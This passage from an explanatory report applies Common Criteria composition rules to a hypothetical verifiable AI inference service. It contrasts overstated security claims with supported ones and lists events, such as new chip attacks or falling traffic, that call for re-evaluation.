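Certificates for the parts can be evidence in an assurance case, but they don't certify the combination. According to Common Criteria, building on a certified component gives no formal assurance about how the components interact or about weaknesses the combination introduces.

The standard describes three ways to compose a product, and the invented service contains all of them:

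| Type of composition | Example in the standard | Example in the service |
|---|---|---|
| Layered: one part runs on top of another | Software on a smartcard chip | The enclave program on its processor |
| Network: parts exchange messages | An application and a directory server | The enclave, the log and the committee |
| Embedded: one part sits inside another | A security library in a larger product | The proof checker in the patient's software |

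Common Criteria provides evaluation methods only for the layered type. One method evaluates a combination of two products that evaluators have already assessed separately. They test the interface and look for weaknesses in the whole, but because they see only part of the design information, the result covers only attackers up to a fairly low level, called Enhanced-Basic. The whole may therefore get a much lower rating than either part.

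The other method, composite evaluation, can cover attackers at the highest level, and the industry uses it for payment cards. The chip's evaluators write a report on the attacks they considered, how well the defences worked and which weaknesses remain. The evaluators of the complete card use that report and test the software on the real chip. A similar method would suit enclaves if processor makers agreed to share such reports.

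For parts that exchange messages, the standard contains only warnings. Their security functions may not fit together, one part may depend on a false assumption about another, and a function may have side effects, such as a hidden channel that leaks keys. In the flaw with the two signatures, for example, the committee falsely assumed that the logged answer was the one the patient had seen. An evaluator assessing a proof, a committee and an enclave together therefore needs more than the standard's ready-made methods.

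### Honest claims

A provider can describe the results in a few plain sentences. The table contrasts some tempting claims with wording that the analysis supports.

| Tempting claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| "Three layers protect every answer." | "An enclave protects every answer. We check about 5% of answers later, after you have read them." |
| "Cheating is impossible." | "If we falsified 3,000 of a month's 300,000 answers, there would be at least a 95% chance of an alarm. This assumes that the log, the lottery, the proof code and your software work, and that nobody misuses the upgrade key." |
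| "Nobody can read your prompt." | "One enclave can read your prompt, or four if we select it for checking. Anyone who breaks into one of them can read it, and you might never find out." |
| "Experts tested the system and found it secure." | "Two testers who knew the design spent 200 hours on it. They found one flaw, which we fixed." |

The patient needs the information in the right-hand column. After reading it, she might decide to use the service for general questions and leave her name out of the prompt.

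### When to evaluate again

An evaluation describes a system on a particular date. If somebody finds a flaw in a certified product, Common Criteria allows the developer to fix the product or exclude the flaw from the claims. Either way, the old results may no longer be valid, and the product needs a new evaluation to keep its assurance.

For a combined inference service, these events should trigger at least a partial one:

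- Researchers publish an attack on a chip, a proof system or a compiler that the service uses.
- The provider changes the model, the enclave program, the circuit or the patient's software.
- An attack becomes much cheaper, as physical attacks on enclaves did with TEE.fail.
- Two of the committee's companies merge or move into the same data centre.
- Customers start to use the answers for something more valuable, such as settling large bets.
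- Traffic falls.

The chance of catching a dishonest provider also depends on traffic, which is easy to forget. If the service answers only 30,000 questions a month, a provider that has broken its enclave and bought the committee can falsify 1% of its answers by changing just 300. The proofs would then catch it only 26% of the time instead of 95%. The monthly claim would no longer hold for a provider that falsifies 1% of its answers, even though the software hadn't changed.

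Some reviews should also happen on a fixed schedule, because people may not notice that an event matters. FMV's *Scheme note 22 vulnerability assessment*, from the Swedish certification body, has evaluators repeat their search for known vulnerabilities if 30 days or more pass before the final report. Operators of a running service could do the same search every month.

Until a new evaluation is complete, the service can rely less on the part in doubt. Virani's design allows its managers to lower the threshold for stronger checks after somebody discloses a hardware flaw, so that fewer requests depend on the enclave alone. This protects integrity if the service has enough capacity for the extra checks. It doesn't keep prompts private, because the checks can't stop a broken enclave from leaking them. The provider would have to move the prompts to unaffected hardware or stop accepting them.
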